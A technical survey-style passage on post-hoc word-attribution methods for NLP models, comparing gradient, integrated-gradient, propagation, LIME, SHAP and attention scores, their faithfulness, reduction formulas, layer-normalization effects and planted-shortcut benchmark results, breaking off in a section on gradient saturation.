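# Shortcomings of post-hoc explanation methods in natural language processing, and the research they call for

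## What post-hoc explanations of language models are

In natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with text and speech, post-hoc explanation methods estimate how much each word of an input contributed to a language model's output, after the model has been trained. Many of these methods were adapted from image recognition, where they colour the pixels that mattered for a label. For text, they usually produce a heat map that shades some words darker than others. People use these maps to find faults in models, audit them and justify decisions. Researchers disagree about whether the shading matches what the model computed.

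### A film review and a classifier

The Stanford Sentiment Treebank is a collection of sentences from film reviews, labelled as positive or negative in sentiment. One positive review is "the year 's best and most unpredictable comedy". Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) use it as an example in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* and imagine a classifier that gives the positive class a probability of 0.91.

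Software first splits the review into eight tokens, which are words or pieces of words: "the", "year", "'s", "best", "and", "most", "unpredictable" and "comedy". For each token, the model retrieves an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers set during training. Layers of arithmetic turn the eight vectors into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the logits are 2.3 for positive and 0 for negative, the probability of positive is e^2.3 / (e^2.3 + 1), or about 0.91.

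Because embeddings consist of continuous numbers, we can measure how the logit responds to small changes in them. The gradient of the positive logit with respect to the embedding of "best" is a list of slopes, one for each number in that embedding. Each slope is the rate at which the logit changes when that number changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. A single backward pass through the network, the same computation that training uses, gives the slopes for all eight tokens.

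El Zini and Awad (2022) point out in *On the Explainability of Natural Language Processing Deep Models* that an embedding dimension has no readable meaning, unlike a pixel, which has a place and a colour. A list of several hundred slopes is therefore no use to a reader, and the slopes have to be reduced to one score per word. Even then, dark shading on "best" doesn't show whether the word's grammar, meaning or context moved the logit.

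### Who wants an explanation, and for what

Madsen and colleagues contrast post-hoc methods with intrinsic ones, in which the model's architecture provides the explanation. A post-hoc method works on a model already in use and cannot lower its accuracy, because it does not change the model. Critics still object that nobody designed such a model to be explainable, so there may be no good reason to expect a short and true explanation of it.

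A developer wants to find errors, especially shortcuts. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2022) gives an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first. On some datasets, models score decently when they receive only the second sentence. The developer of the film classifier would likewise want to know whether "comedy" alone accounts for the 0.91.

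An auditor examines the model later and has narrower questions. Banks already have to check their models after building them, and Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, add that a model for credit applications in the United States must comply with a law against discrimination in lending. A rejected applicant wants the reasons for that one decision, and the European Union's data protection regulation partly supports this demand. The format of attribution methods suits this last need best, since they explain one prediction at a time.

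Calderon and Reichart retrieved over 14,000 papers, kept about 2,000 relevant ones and had a language model classify them. In practice, users outside NLP favoured LIME and SHAP, two methods that also come from outside NLP, probably because the software is easy to run.

### The standard methods

In the formulas below, $x$ stands for the embeddings of all $n$ tokens, $x_i$ for the embedding of token $i$, and $x_{i,k}$ for the $k$-th number of $x_i$. $f(x)$ is the logit being explained. Several methods also need a baseline $x'$, an input that represents the absence of information.

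The simplest score is the size of the gradient. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, give it as the length of the vector of slopes:

$$\text{Gradient}_i=\sqrt{\sum_k\left(\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_{i,k}}\right)^2}$$

The logic is sensitivity: a token matters if a slight change to its embedding would move the logit a lot. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the number it belongs to before adding up:

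$$\text{GradientInput}_i=\sum_k x_{i,k}\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_{i,k}}$$

Multiplying a gradient by its input estimates how much the input contributes to the output, instead of how sensitive the output is to it. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a linear model of two investments, in which final capital equals 1.05 times the first plus 10 times the second. Final capital is more sensitive to the second investment. But if an investor puts 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes more, at 105,000 compared with 10,000.

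Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, average the slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\text{IG}_i=\sum_k (x_{i,k}-x'_{i,k})\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_{i,k}}\,d\alpha$$

The method credits each token with the change in the logit that its embedding contributes as the input moves from a "no information" baseline to the full review. For text, the inventors suggested a baseline of all zeros, while others use padding tokens, which extend short inputs to a fixed length. Approximating the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

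The method has a property called completeness:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{IG}_i=f(x)-f(x')$$

To prove completeness, let $g(\alpha)$ be the logit a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line. By the chain rule, the derivative of $g$ is the sum, over all embedding numbers, of slope times distance to travel. Integrating that derivative from 0 to 1 gives $g(1)-g(0)$, which is the logit of the review minus the logit of the baseline. If the baseline has a logit of 0.1, the eight scores must add up to 2.2. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows that any smooth path between the same two endpoints gives the same sum, but how that sum is divided among the tokens depends on the path.

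Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the logit as a quantity to hand back through the network, layer by layer. Each unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one supplied:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}+b_j+\epsilon_j}\,R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $i$ times its connection weight to $j$, $b_j$ is a constant that the network adds, and $\epsilon_j$ is a small number that keeps the denominator away from zero. DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, divides up differences from a baseline instead. It runs the baseline through the network, records the values $\bar z_{ij}$, and then hands back $f(x)-f(x')$:

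$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}-\bar z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}(z_{i'j}-\bar z_{i'j})}\,R_j$$

Both methods score a token by summing the relevance over the numbers in its embedding, and both are closely related to the gradient methods. Ancona and colleagues proved that this form of LRP equals gradient times input when the network's only nonlinearity is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. They also found that DeepLIFT approximated integrated gradients well in most of their tests and took little compute, though it loses completeness in networks that multiply activations together.

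Sources disagree on whether DeepLIFT and LRP satisfy implementation invariance, meaning that two networks computing the same function receive the same scores. Sarpong and Commey say that both methods do under their standard rules, but Sundararajan and colleagues deny it because the chain rule fails for finite differences. A small example supports the denial for DeepLIFT. Network A computes ReLU(ReLU(u) − 1 − ReLU(v)), and network B computes ReLU(ReLU(u − 1) − ReLU(v)). Their outputs agree for every u and v. At u = 3 and v = 1, both output 1, but with a baseline of zeros, DeepLIFT gives u and v scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in network A and 2 and −1 in network B, so its scores depend partly on implementation details that don't affect any prediction.

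Other methods need no gradients. Leave-one-out removes or masks a token and records the change:

$$\text{LOO}_i=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i})$$

If deleting "best" sharply lowers the logit, the word mattered to the model's output. Explaining the film review this way takes nine runs of the model, one on the full text and one for each deletion.

LIME deletes many random combinations of tokens and fits a simple linear model to the results. Let $z$ be a string of eight zeros and ones, and $x_z$ the review with only the tokens marked 1 left in:

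$$\min_{w}\sum_z \pi(z)\Big(f(x_z)-w_0-\sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_i|w_i|$$

The fitted weight $w_i$ is the score of token $i$. The function $\pi$ gives more influence to versions close to the original, and the last term pushes small weights to zero so that only a few tokens have nonzero scores. The method assumes that a complicated model behaves almost linearly near a single input.

SHAP takes its formula from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. With $v(S)$ as the logit when only the tokens in set $S$ are present,

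$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

This is the average change that token $i$ makes when the tokens are added in random order. The scores satisfy completeness, with the empty input as baseline. Eight tokens have 256 subsets, which is manageable, but the number doubles with each further token. Kernel SHAP, the common approximation, therefore samples subsets and fits a weighted linear model, as LIME does. Its weights are chosen so that the fit recovers the Shapley values when it covers every subset. For the film review, a subset of one or seven tokens counts twenty times as much as a subset of four.

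Attention weights are the last candidate. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer updates a token by mixing in information from others, in proportions

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors of length $d$ that the model computes from tokens $i$ and $j$. The average weight that token $j$ receives from the others serves as its score, on the reasoning that a model draws most on what it needs most. Sun and colleagues classify attention as part of the model and not as a post-hoc method, while Calderon and Reichart file it with post-hoc attribution. The larger quarrel is over whether the weights explain anything. Critics found that they agreed poorly with gradient and leave-one-out scores, and that quite different weights often left the prediction unchanged. Defenders replied that one cannot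 swap the weights and ignore the rest of the network that trained along with them. Sun and colleagues left the question open.

For a linear model with a baseline of zeros, gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, leave-one-out and Shapley values all give identical scores. The scores differ once words interact. Sarpong and Commey use a minimal example, a model that multiplies two inputs. Suppose the embeddings of "best" and "unpredictable" are each the single number 1, and the logit is their product. The baseline is zero for both words, so the logit rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input.

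| Method | "best" | "unpredictable" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Removing either word eliminates the whole output, so leave-one-out gives each word full credit. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value divide a single unit of credit between the two words. Every row is correct, because the methods measure different things.

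All of these methods are still in everyday use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses token ablation (leave-one-out, replacing each token with a padding token), integrated gradients and attention, and describes all three as commonly used.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that earlier work often conflated. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. If nearly every comedy in the training data had a positive label, the film classifier might learn to rely almost entirely on the token "comedy". A heat map with dark shading on "best" would then be plausible but unfaithful. A faithful map would shade "comedy" instead, and readers would think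 the classifier or the map was broken.

Their own illustration is more troubling because the unfaithful explanation in it is useful. Imagine a system that shades random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the maps that shade content words, which look nicer, and they make better decisions, although the shading has no connection with the model's computation. Researchers who measured only users' success would recommend the system.

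More is at stake when a judge takes a risk score and its explanation at face value. According to Lyu and colleagues, experiments on predicting reoffending, college admission and credit have shown that unfaithful explanations can hide a model's reliance on race or gender.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because a person able to recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model. They also think the search for perfectly faithful methods is futile, because any explanation simplifies the model and critics will always be able to find inputs where it goes wrong. They instead want a way to establish that a method is faithful enough for a certain task or region of inputs. They leave the formal criterion to later work. Treating faithfulness as a matter of degree seems right, but someone must still decide how much is enough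 for each use, since a developer looking for bugs can tolerate far more error than a court can.

### The open problems of 2021

Sun and colleagues ended their October 2021 review with seven open problems. The list reflects informed opinion at a time when most of this research concerned classifiers, and it is a convenient baseline for judging later work.

Critics objected first that researchers kept proposing methods without settling what interpretability is, or what "human-understandable" means when one person can follow a piece of reasoning and another cannot. Without a definition, there was no accepted automatic test, and people mostly judged explanations by eye. ERASER, a benchmark with automatic measures, still needed human labels in their view. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, relying on such labels is a more serious problem than the inconvenience of collecting them, because agreement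 with them measures an explanation's plausibility rather than its faithfulness to the model.

Sun and colleagues urged researchers to design explanations for particular users, since developers and end users may want different things from them. They also noted that nearly all methods served text classification. A classifier has one logit to explain, but a summary or translation is a sequence of outputs, and it is hard to tie one input token to an entire text.

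They also worried that methods contradict each other. In their example, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and gradient times input highlight very different words in the same hostile film review. They prefer integrated gradients because it picks out "bad", "sucks" and "hate", but this is a judgment about plausibility and doesn't show whether the explanation is faithful to the model. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) still starts from the observation that methods disagree on the same input and model.

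Another problem was that some interpretability methods make a model less accurate. This concerns models trained to explain themselves, since post-hoc methods don't change the model. Lyu and colleagues later found the evidence mixed, with accuracy falling in some studies and rising in others, particularly where training data were scarce.

Finally, Sun and colleagues knew of no systematic way to use an explanation alongside a working model so that a person could judge how far to trust a particular result.

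## Turning an embedding gradient into one score per word

Researchers in this field often test explanation methods on BERT, a transformer from Google. In its base version, the gradient for each token has 768 slopes. Researchers use several formulas to reduce these to one score, and the choice of formula can reverse the ranking of the tokens.

The gradient score defined earlier is the L2 norm of a token's slopes, and gradient times input is the dot product of the slopes with the embedding. Researchers also use the L1 norm and the mean. With $g_i$ as the gradient for token $i$ and $d$ as the number of dimensions, the L1 norm and the mean are

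$$\|g_i\|_1=\sum_k|g_{i,k}|\qquad \bar g_i=\frac{1}{d}\sum_k g_{i,k}$$

The L2 norm of a token's gradient is the rate at which the logit changes when the embedding moves in the most effective direction. The L1 norm is the highest rate possible when every number in the embedding can move equally far at once. Both norms discard the sign, so a word that counts strongly against the positive class gets the same dark shade as a word that counts strongly for it.

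The mean keeps the sign but lets positive and negative slopes cancel, which loses much of the gradient's size. It measures the slope only in the direction in which all the embedding's numbers increase equally, and that direction has no special linguistic meaning.

The dot product also keeps the sign. It uses only the part of the gradient that lies along the embedding, so a steep slope at right angles to the embedding contributes nothing to the score.

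Three words with two-dimensional embeddings are enough to make the formulas disagree.

| Word | Embedding | Gradient | L1 norm | L2 norm | Mean | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | (0, 3) | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| B | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 2 |
| C | (3, −1) | (2, −2) | 4 | 2.83 | 0 | 8 |
| Ranking | | | C, A, B | A, C, B | A, B, C | C, B, A |

Word A has the steepest gradient, but it ranks last by dot product because its embedding has no component in that direction. Word C's slopes of 2 and −2 cancel in the mean, but their contributions to the dot product add up because the embedding's components have the same signs as the slopes.

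### Changing the embeddings without changing the model

Suppose an engineer adds (0, 3) to every embedding and adjusts the next layer to subtract it. The predictions and gradients stay the same, but the dot products become 9 for A, 5 for B and 2 for C, so the ranking reverses from C, B, A to A, B, C.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) made this argument in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. If a unit in the first layer computes $w\cdot x+b$ and every input moves by a vector $m$, then replacing the constant $b$ with $b-w\cdot m$ restores the old value:

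$$w\cdot(x+m)+(b-w\cdot m)=w\cdot x+b$$

The researchers tested this on images of handwritten digits. One network received pixels coded from 0 to 1, and its twin received the same pixels coded from −1 to 0, with its constants adjusted to compensate. The two networks made identical predictions and had identical gradient maps, but gradient times input produced different maps. By shifting the pixels in the pattern of a checkered box, the researchers could also make the box appear in the explanation of a digit.

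They ran no experiment on text, but the same algebra applies. BERT adds a position vector to each word's embedding, so one could add $m$ to all the word embeddings and subtract it from all the position vectors without affecting anything downstream. The gradient times input scores would still change, because the method measures each word against an embedding of zeros, and zeros stand for something else after the shift. The ranking therefore depends on a baseline that nobody chose deliberately.

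The shift does not change the norms, since they use only the gradient, but rescaling the embeddings does. If the second number of every embedding is multiplied by ten and the next layer divides it by ten, the model still computes the same function, but the second slope of each word shrinks to a tenth. For the same three words, the L2 norms become 0.3 for A, 1.00 for B and 2.01 for C, and the ranking changes from A, C, B to C, B, A. The dot products stay at 0, 2 and 8, because the larger embedding offsets the smaller slope. So every reduction in the table can give different scores after some change of coordinates that leaves the model's function the same.

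### What layer normalization does to the dot product

Transformers contain a step that causes more specific trouble. Layer normalization takes a vector, subtracts the mean of its numbers and divides by their standard deviation:

$$y_k=\frac{x_k-\bar{x}}{\sqrt{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}(x)}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The vector (3, 1) has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so it becomes (1, −1). Its double, (6, 2), also becomes (1, −1). Rescaling the vector therefore has almost no effect on the logit. Gradient times input is the dot product of the vector and its gradient, which measures how fast the logit changes as the vector is rescaled. So where layer normalization acts directly on a vector, this score is almost zero, however much the model relies on the token.

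Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) derived the exact loss in *XAI for Transformers*. If $R(x)$ is the total gradient-times-input score of the numbers entering the layer and $R(y)$ the total for those leaving it, then

$$R(x)=\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}(x)}\right)R(y)$$

With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 of the relevance passes through layer normalization. This has been called a relevance collapse. Attention also makes the total relevance of its inputs differ from that of its outputs, because the attention weights themselves depend on the tokens.

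The same formula also makes the mean of the gradient zero, although Ali and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. Adding 5 to both numbers of (3, 1) gives (8, 6), which again normalizes to (1, −1). The logit therefore stays the same when all the numbers rise by the same amount. The mean of the gradient is the slope in that direction, up to a constant factor, so it must be zero. Positive and negative entries do not cancel in the norms.

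Their remedy is to treat the normalization denominator and the attention weights as constants during the backward pass, then compute gradient times input as usual. This takes a few code changes and no extra running time. To test it, they started with a sentence of only unknown-word tokens, restored the real words from the highest score to the lowest, and recorded the model's probability for the correct class at each step. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a random order scored 0.664 and plain gradient times input 0.847. Freezing only the attention weights raised that to 0.855, freezing only the normalization raised it to 0.907, and freezing both raised it to 0.908, so normalization was clearly the larger problem. Plain gradient times input still beat a random order on all nine of their datasets, so the collapse had not destroyed all the information in its scores.

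### Planted shortcuts as a test

To find out which reduction ranks words correctly, researchers need a model whose reasons for its predictions are already known. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) built such models in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by planting those reasons in the training data.

They took three English datasets with two labels each: the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST-2), with about 20 tokens per text; IMDB film reviews, about ten times as long; and Wikipedia comments, of which 9 per cent are toxic. To each they added synthetic examples, which made the dataset 20 per cent larger. A synthetic example is an ordinary text with invented tokens inserted at random positions and a label that depends only on those tokens. The shortcut came in three types:

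- **Single token.** One invented token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- **Token in context.** The label token counts only if a second special token also appears in the text.
- **Ordered pair.** Both label tokens appear, and whichever comes first decides the label.

The two-token types imitate shortcuts that models learn from real data, such as a rating of "3 out of 10" in a review, where "3" alone is not enough to predict the label. For these types, the researchers also inserted single special tokens into ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that a special token alone would not mark a text as synthetic.

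Two checks establish that the model relies on the planted tokens. Models trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7 per cent on every test set in which all texts contain the shortcut, while models trained on the original data scored 50 per cent there, no better than chance. Learning the shortcut lowered accuracy on ordinary test data by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so the models trained on the mixed data had learned the real task as well.

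The researchers then scored each attribution method by its precision. If the shortcut has $k$ tokens, precision is the share of the $k$ top-ranked tokens that belong to it, averaged over the test set. They also recorded the mean rank, the average depth in the ranking at which all the planted tokens have been found.

They ran the test on BERT and on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one token at a time. The table gives BERT's precision for single-token, token-in-context and ordered-pair shortcuts, in that order. Integrated gradients are computed from the logit, and LIME uses 3,000 deletions per text.

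| Method on BERT | SST-2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L1 or L2 norm | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.99, 0.87, 0.96 | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41, 0.44, 0.42 | 0.41, 0.38, 0.41 | 0.41, 0.45, 0.44 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29, 0.58, 0.31 | 0.59, 0.35, 0.50 | 0.41, 0.43, 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29, 0.58, 0.31 | 0.59, 0.35, 0.50 | 0.41, 0.43, 0.47 |
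| Integrated gradients, mask-token baseline | 0.71, 0.58, 0.71 | 0.99, 0.64, 0.61 | 0.70, 0.50, 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.79, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.28, 0.47, 0.27 | 0.36, 0.46, 0.18 |
| LIME, unknown-word token | 0.98, 0.88, 0.77 | 0.99, 0.77, 0.71 | 1.00, 0.59, 0.78 |
| LIME, mask token | 0.98, 0.62, 0.78 | 0.93, 0.76, 0.67 | 0.99, 0.58, 0.70 |
| LIME, tokens erased | 0.94, 0.63, 0.65 | 1.00, 0.78, 0.74 | 0.94, 0.59, 0.58 |

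The norm of the gradient, the crudest method in the table, scored 0.99 or more in seven of the nine settings, while the mean of the same gradients scored below 0.5 in all nine. Starting from the probability instead of the logit hardly affected either, but it hurt integrated gradients with the mask-token baseline, which fell from 0.70 to 0.28 on single tokens in the toxicity data. Raising the number of integration steps from 100 to 1,000 barely helped. LIME did best when it replaced words with the unknown-word token. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because that token appears in BERT's training on the task, whereas the mask token appears only in pretraining.

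The methods ranked quite differently on the LSTM. Gradient times input had a precision of 1.0 for single tokens on all three datasets, but only 0.35 for the token in context on IMDB. The L2 norm scored about 0.5 on the two-token shortcuts, which is what a method would score by finding only one token of each pair, and only 0.37 on single tokens in the toxicity data. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline, among the worst methods on BERT, scored between 0.67 and 1.00 when computed from the logit.

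### Does normalization explain the BERT results?

Bastings and colleagues do not discuss layer normalization, but they conjecture that BERT's residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy than the LSTM's. This would help explain why the norms do well on BERT, but not why the mean and the dot product do badly on the same gradients.

Layer normalization could explain why the dot product and the mean both failed as ways to reduce the gradient to one score per word, though this is an inference from the reported numbers. BERT adds the word, position and segment vectors (a segment vector marks which of two input texts a token belongs to) and normalizes the sum before doing anything else with it. The dot product of that sum with its gradient should therefore be close to zero, and so should the gradient's mean.

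Normalization explains why gradient times input matches integrated gradients with a zero baseline. Moving along the straight line from zeros to the input only rescales each vector, and normalization undoes the rescaling. The gradients along the path differ in length but not in direction, so averaging them doesn't change the ranking. In the table, the rows for the two methods agree to two decimals in all nine settings.

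With gradient times input on IMDB, the single planted token ranked first in 59 per cent of the reviews, yet its mean rank was 106. In the other 41 per cent, its rank must have averaged about 257, which is near the bottom for reviews of that length. The token apparently received an extreme score in nearly every review, but often with the wrong sign. This could happen if the positive and negative terms in each word's sum nearly cancelled. The small remainder would tend to be largest where the gradient is largest, and its sign would mean little.

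Normalization does not seem to be the only problem, because the mean also did badly on the LSTM (precisions from 0.20 to 0.60), which has no layer normalization. Averaging positive and negative values together is evidently harmful by itself. The cancellation caused by normalization is also exact only for the vector that enters the normalization. Multiplying the gradient by the word's own embedding, without the position and segment vectors, need not give a small result. The result equals the score of the omitted vectors with the sign reversed, so it is hardly a better measure of the word.

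An earlier comparison fits this account fairly well. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) multiplied gradients by inputs element by element, then reduced the products to either their mean or their L2 norm. On three tasks with BERT, the mean scored 0.364, 0.432 and 0.307, averaged over several quality measures, while the L2 norm scored 0.796, 0.676 and 0.754. The mean's lower scores must come from positive and negative products cancelling, which the L2 norm prevents. They conjecture instead that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between tokens, but the mean of the products is the dot product divided by 768, and dividing every score by the same number can't change their ranking.

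For plain gradients, by contrast, they found almost no difference between the mean and the L2 norm, at 0.772 and 0.781 on natural language inference. This seems to contradict Bastings and colleagues. One possible reason is that some software, including the widely used Captum library, returns the absolute values of gradients by default. The mean of absolute values is the L1 norm divided by the number of dimensions, so two studies that both report "the mean" may have computed different things. Bastings and colleagues blame the signed mean, which is taken without absolute values, for the 12 to 13 per cent accuracy that another group had reported when looking for single-token shortcuts in SST-2.

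These results come from one checkpoint and one training run per setting, and cover only English texts with two possible labels. The planted shortcuts were purely lexical, so the results offer no guidance to a developer who suspects a subtler one, such as word overlap between two sentences. An unsigned norm can also show that a token matters, but not which label it favours.

### Words that the tokenizer splits

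In the film review, every word was a single token. A tokenizer with a smaller vocabulary might split "unpredictable" into "un", "predict" and "able", and the three token scores would then have to be combined into one score for the word.

Adding the scores of a word's pieces is the usual way to score the whole word, but it does not suit every method of reducing a gradient to a single number. Suppose the tokenizer splits "unpredictable" into three pieces, each with a gradient whose L2 norm is 1, while the unsplit word "best" has a norm of 2. Adding the three norms gives "unpredictable" a score of 3 and ranks it first. Joining the three gradients into one long vector and taking its norm gives √3, or about 1.73, which ranks "best" first. Taking the average or maximum of the three norms gives 1. The ranking of the two words therefore depends on how the tokenizer splits "unpredictable" and how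 the programmer combines the gradients of its pieces.

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) avoid this inconsistency in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* by using the L1 norm or the squared L2 norm. Both are sums over the embedding dimensions, so adding the scores of a word's pieces gives the same result as scoring the word as one unit. With squared norms, "unpredictable" scores 3 and "best" scores 4. Dot products and integrated gradients also add up consistently, and summing them preserves completeness where the method has it, but positive and negative scores can cancel, so a word with pieces at 2 and −2 scores zero.

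Summing unsigned scores also favors longer passages. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) and *TracLLM* (2025) both include a baseline that estimates how much a passage contributed to a model's answer by adding up the L1 norms of all its tokens. Every extra token adds to the total, so a long irrelevant passage can outrank a short decisive one. *TracLLM* attributes the baseline's weak results to noisy gradients and does not mention length.

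Tokenizers also make scores hard to compare between models. When Arras and colleagues ranked tokens at random, the correct token was in the top two 8 per cent of the time for BERT and 28 per cent of the time for GPT-2, an early generative model from OpenAI. They attribute the difference to BERT's tokenizer, which produces longer inputs. The planted-shortcut experiments do not measure any of these effects, because Bastings and colleagues added their invented tokens to the vocabulary, so the tokenizer never split them.

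### Tests on larger models

Papers on large language models use different reductions. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) takes the L1 norm of gradients but the L2 norm of gradient times input, citing Atanasova and colleagues. *DBR* (2025), which looks for shortcut words to train models not to rely on them, takes the L2 norm of integrated gradients. *ABLE* (2026) uses the dot product by default, because it needs only one forward and one backward pass and is easy to analyse mathematically. These are sensible reasons for choosing a method, but they don't show whether its ranking is right.

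In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) compared the reductions on Gemma-2b, a Google model with about two billion parameters. They had a second model rewrite the top-ranked tokens and recorded what share of a text it had to replace before Gemma's answer changed, up to a limit of 50 per cent. The lower the share, the better the ranking. On a version of Gemma trained specifically for SST-2, one of their rewriting models had to replace 33.5 per cent of the tokens with the L1 norm, 33.4 with the L2 norm, 40.5 with the dot product and 44.6 with a random ranking. On a general-purpose version trained to follow instructions, the results were much closer, at 41.4, 41.5, 42.9 and 44.8 per cent in the same order. For news articles, no method consistently beat a random ranking on that version. The choice between L1 and L2 made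 little difference throughout, as it had on BERT.

Arras and colleagues evaluated the scores on sentences where the model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. They checked whether a token of the verb's subject had one of the two highest scores. The table includes AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to transformers.

| Model | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | AttnLRP | Random |
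|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.775 | 0.292 | 0.775 | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.592 | 0.262 | 0.705 | 0.277 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.579 | 0.321 | 0.779 | 0.277 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.283 | 0.365 | 0.884 | 0.241 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.275 | 0.377 | 0.885 | 0.241 |

Arras and colleagues found that the gradient norm had a clear lead on BERT, but on Llama 3, Meta's family of open models, it barely beat chance and did worse than the dot product. They could not explain why model families differ so much. Their test is also less reliable than one based on a planted token, because it assumes that a model that picks the right verb did so by using the subject.

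*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It combines the effects of masking and restoring the top-ranked tokens into one score, where higher is better. The dot product scored much higher than the plain gradient on reading comprehension (29.15 against −3.27), but slightly lower on factual recall (8.69 against 10.80). Both scored low on film reviews, with 1.69 for the dot product and 0.06 for the gradient. The advice to take the norm, which is based on BERT, therefore needs to be tested again before it is applied to current models.

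AttnLRP's lead on Llama suggests that the fault lies more in how the gradient is computed than in how it is reduced to one score per word. Arras and colleagues proved that one can compute AttnLRP as gradient times input with a modified backward pass, similar to the remedy of Ali and colleagues. It therefore ends in the same dot product with the embedding. On Llama-3.2-1B, changing only the backward pass through normalization, attention and the other nonlinear steps raised the score from 0.365 to 0.884, a far larger gain than any switch between norm and dot product achieved on that model.

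## Gradient saturation

A gradient shows how strongly a model's output responds to a small change in a word, not how much the word contributed. In a linear model, such as the earlier one of two investments, one quantity converts easily into the other:

$$y=\sum_i w_i x_i$$

The slope of $y$ with respect to $x_i$ is $w_i$, and $x_i$ contributes $w_i x_i$ to $y$, compared with a value of zero. The slope is the same everywhere, so it doesn't matter where we measure it.

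Saturation occurs in a neural network when an input has had its full effect and the output levels off. The slope then falls towards zero, even if the input raised the output a great deal. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a function equivalent to $1-e^{-5x}$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by 0.993, but the slope at 1 is only 0.034. Gradient times input is also 0.034, about 3 per cent of the true contribution.

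### Saturation in the final probability

With two classes, the softmax reduces to the sigmoid function of $z$, the difference between the two logits:

$$\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}\qquad \sigma'(z)=\sigma(z)\,(1-\sigma(z))$$

The slope is 0.25 at $z=0$ and 0.083 at $z=2.3$, the film review's value. At $z=6$, where the probability is 0.9975, the slope is about 0.0025, a hundredth of what it is at zero.

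This saturation does not change the ranking of words within one review. By the chain rule, the gradient of the probability is $\sigma'(z)$ times the gradient of $z$, and $\sigma'(z)$ is the same for every word. If "best" and "comedy" have gradient norms of 4 and 2 for $z$, they have norms of 0.010 and 0.005 for the probability at $z=6$, and "best" still ranks first. The small factor is misleading only when comparing scores between reviews, because it makes it look as if no word mattered to a very confident prediction.

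With more than two classes, the gradients of the other logits come in as well, as Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, show. For a target class $t$ with probability $p_t$ and logit $f_t$, their formula rearranges to

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x}=p_t(1-p_t)\left[\frac{\partial f_t}{\partial x}-\sum_{c\neq t}\frac{p_c}{1-p_t}\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x}\right]$$

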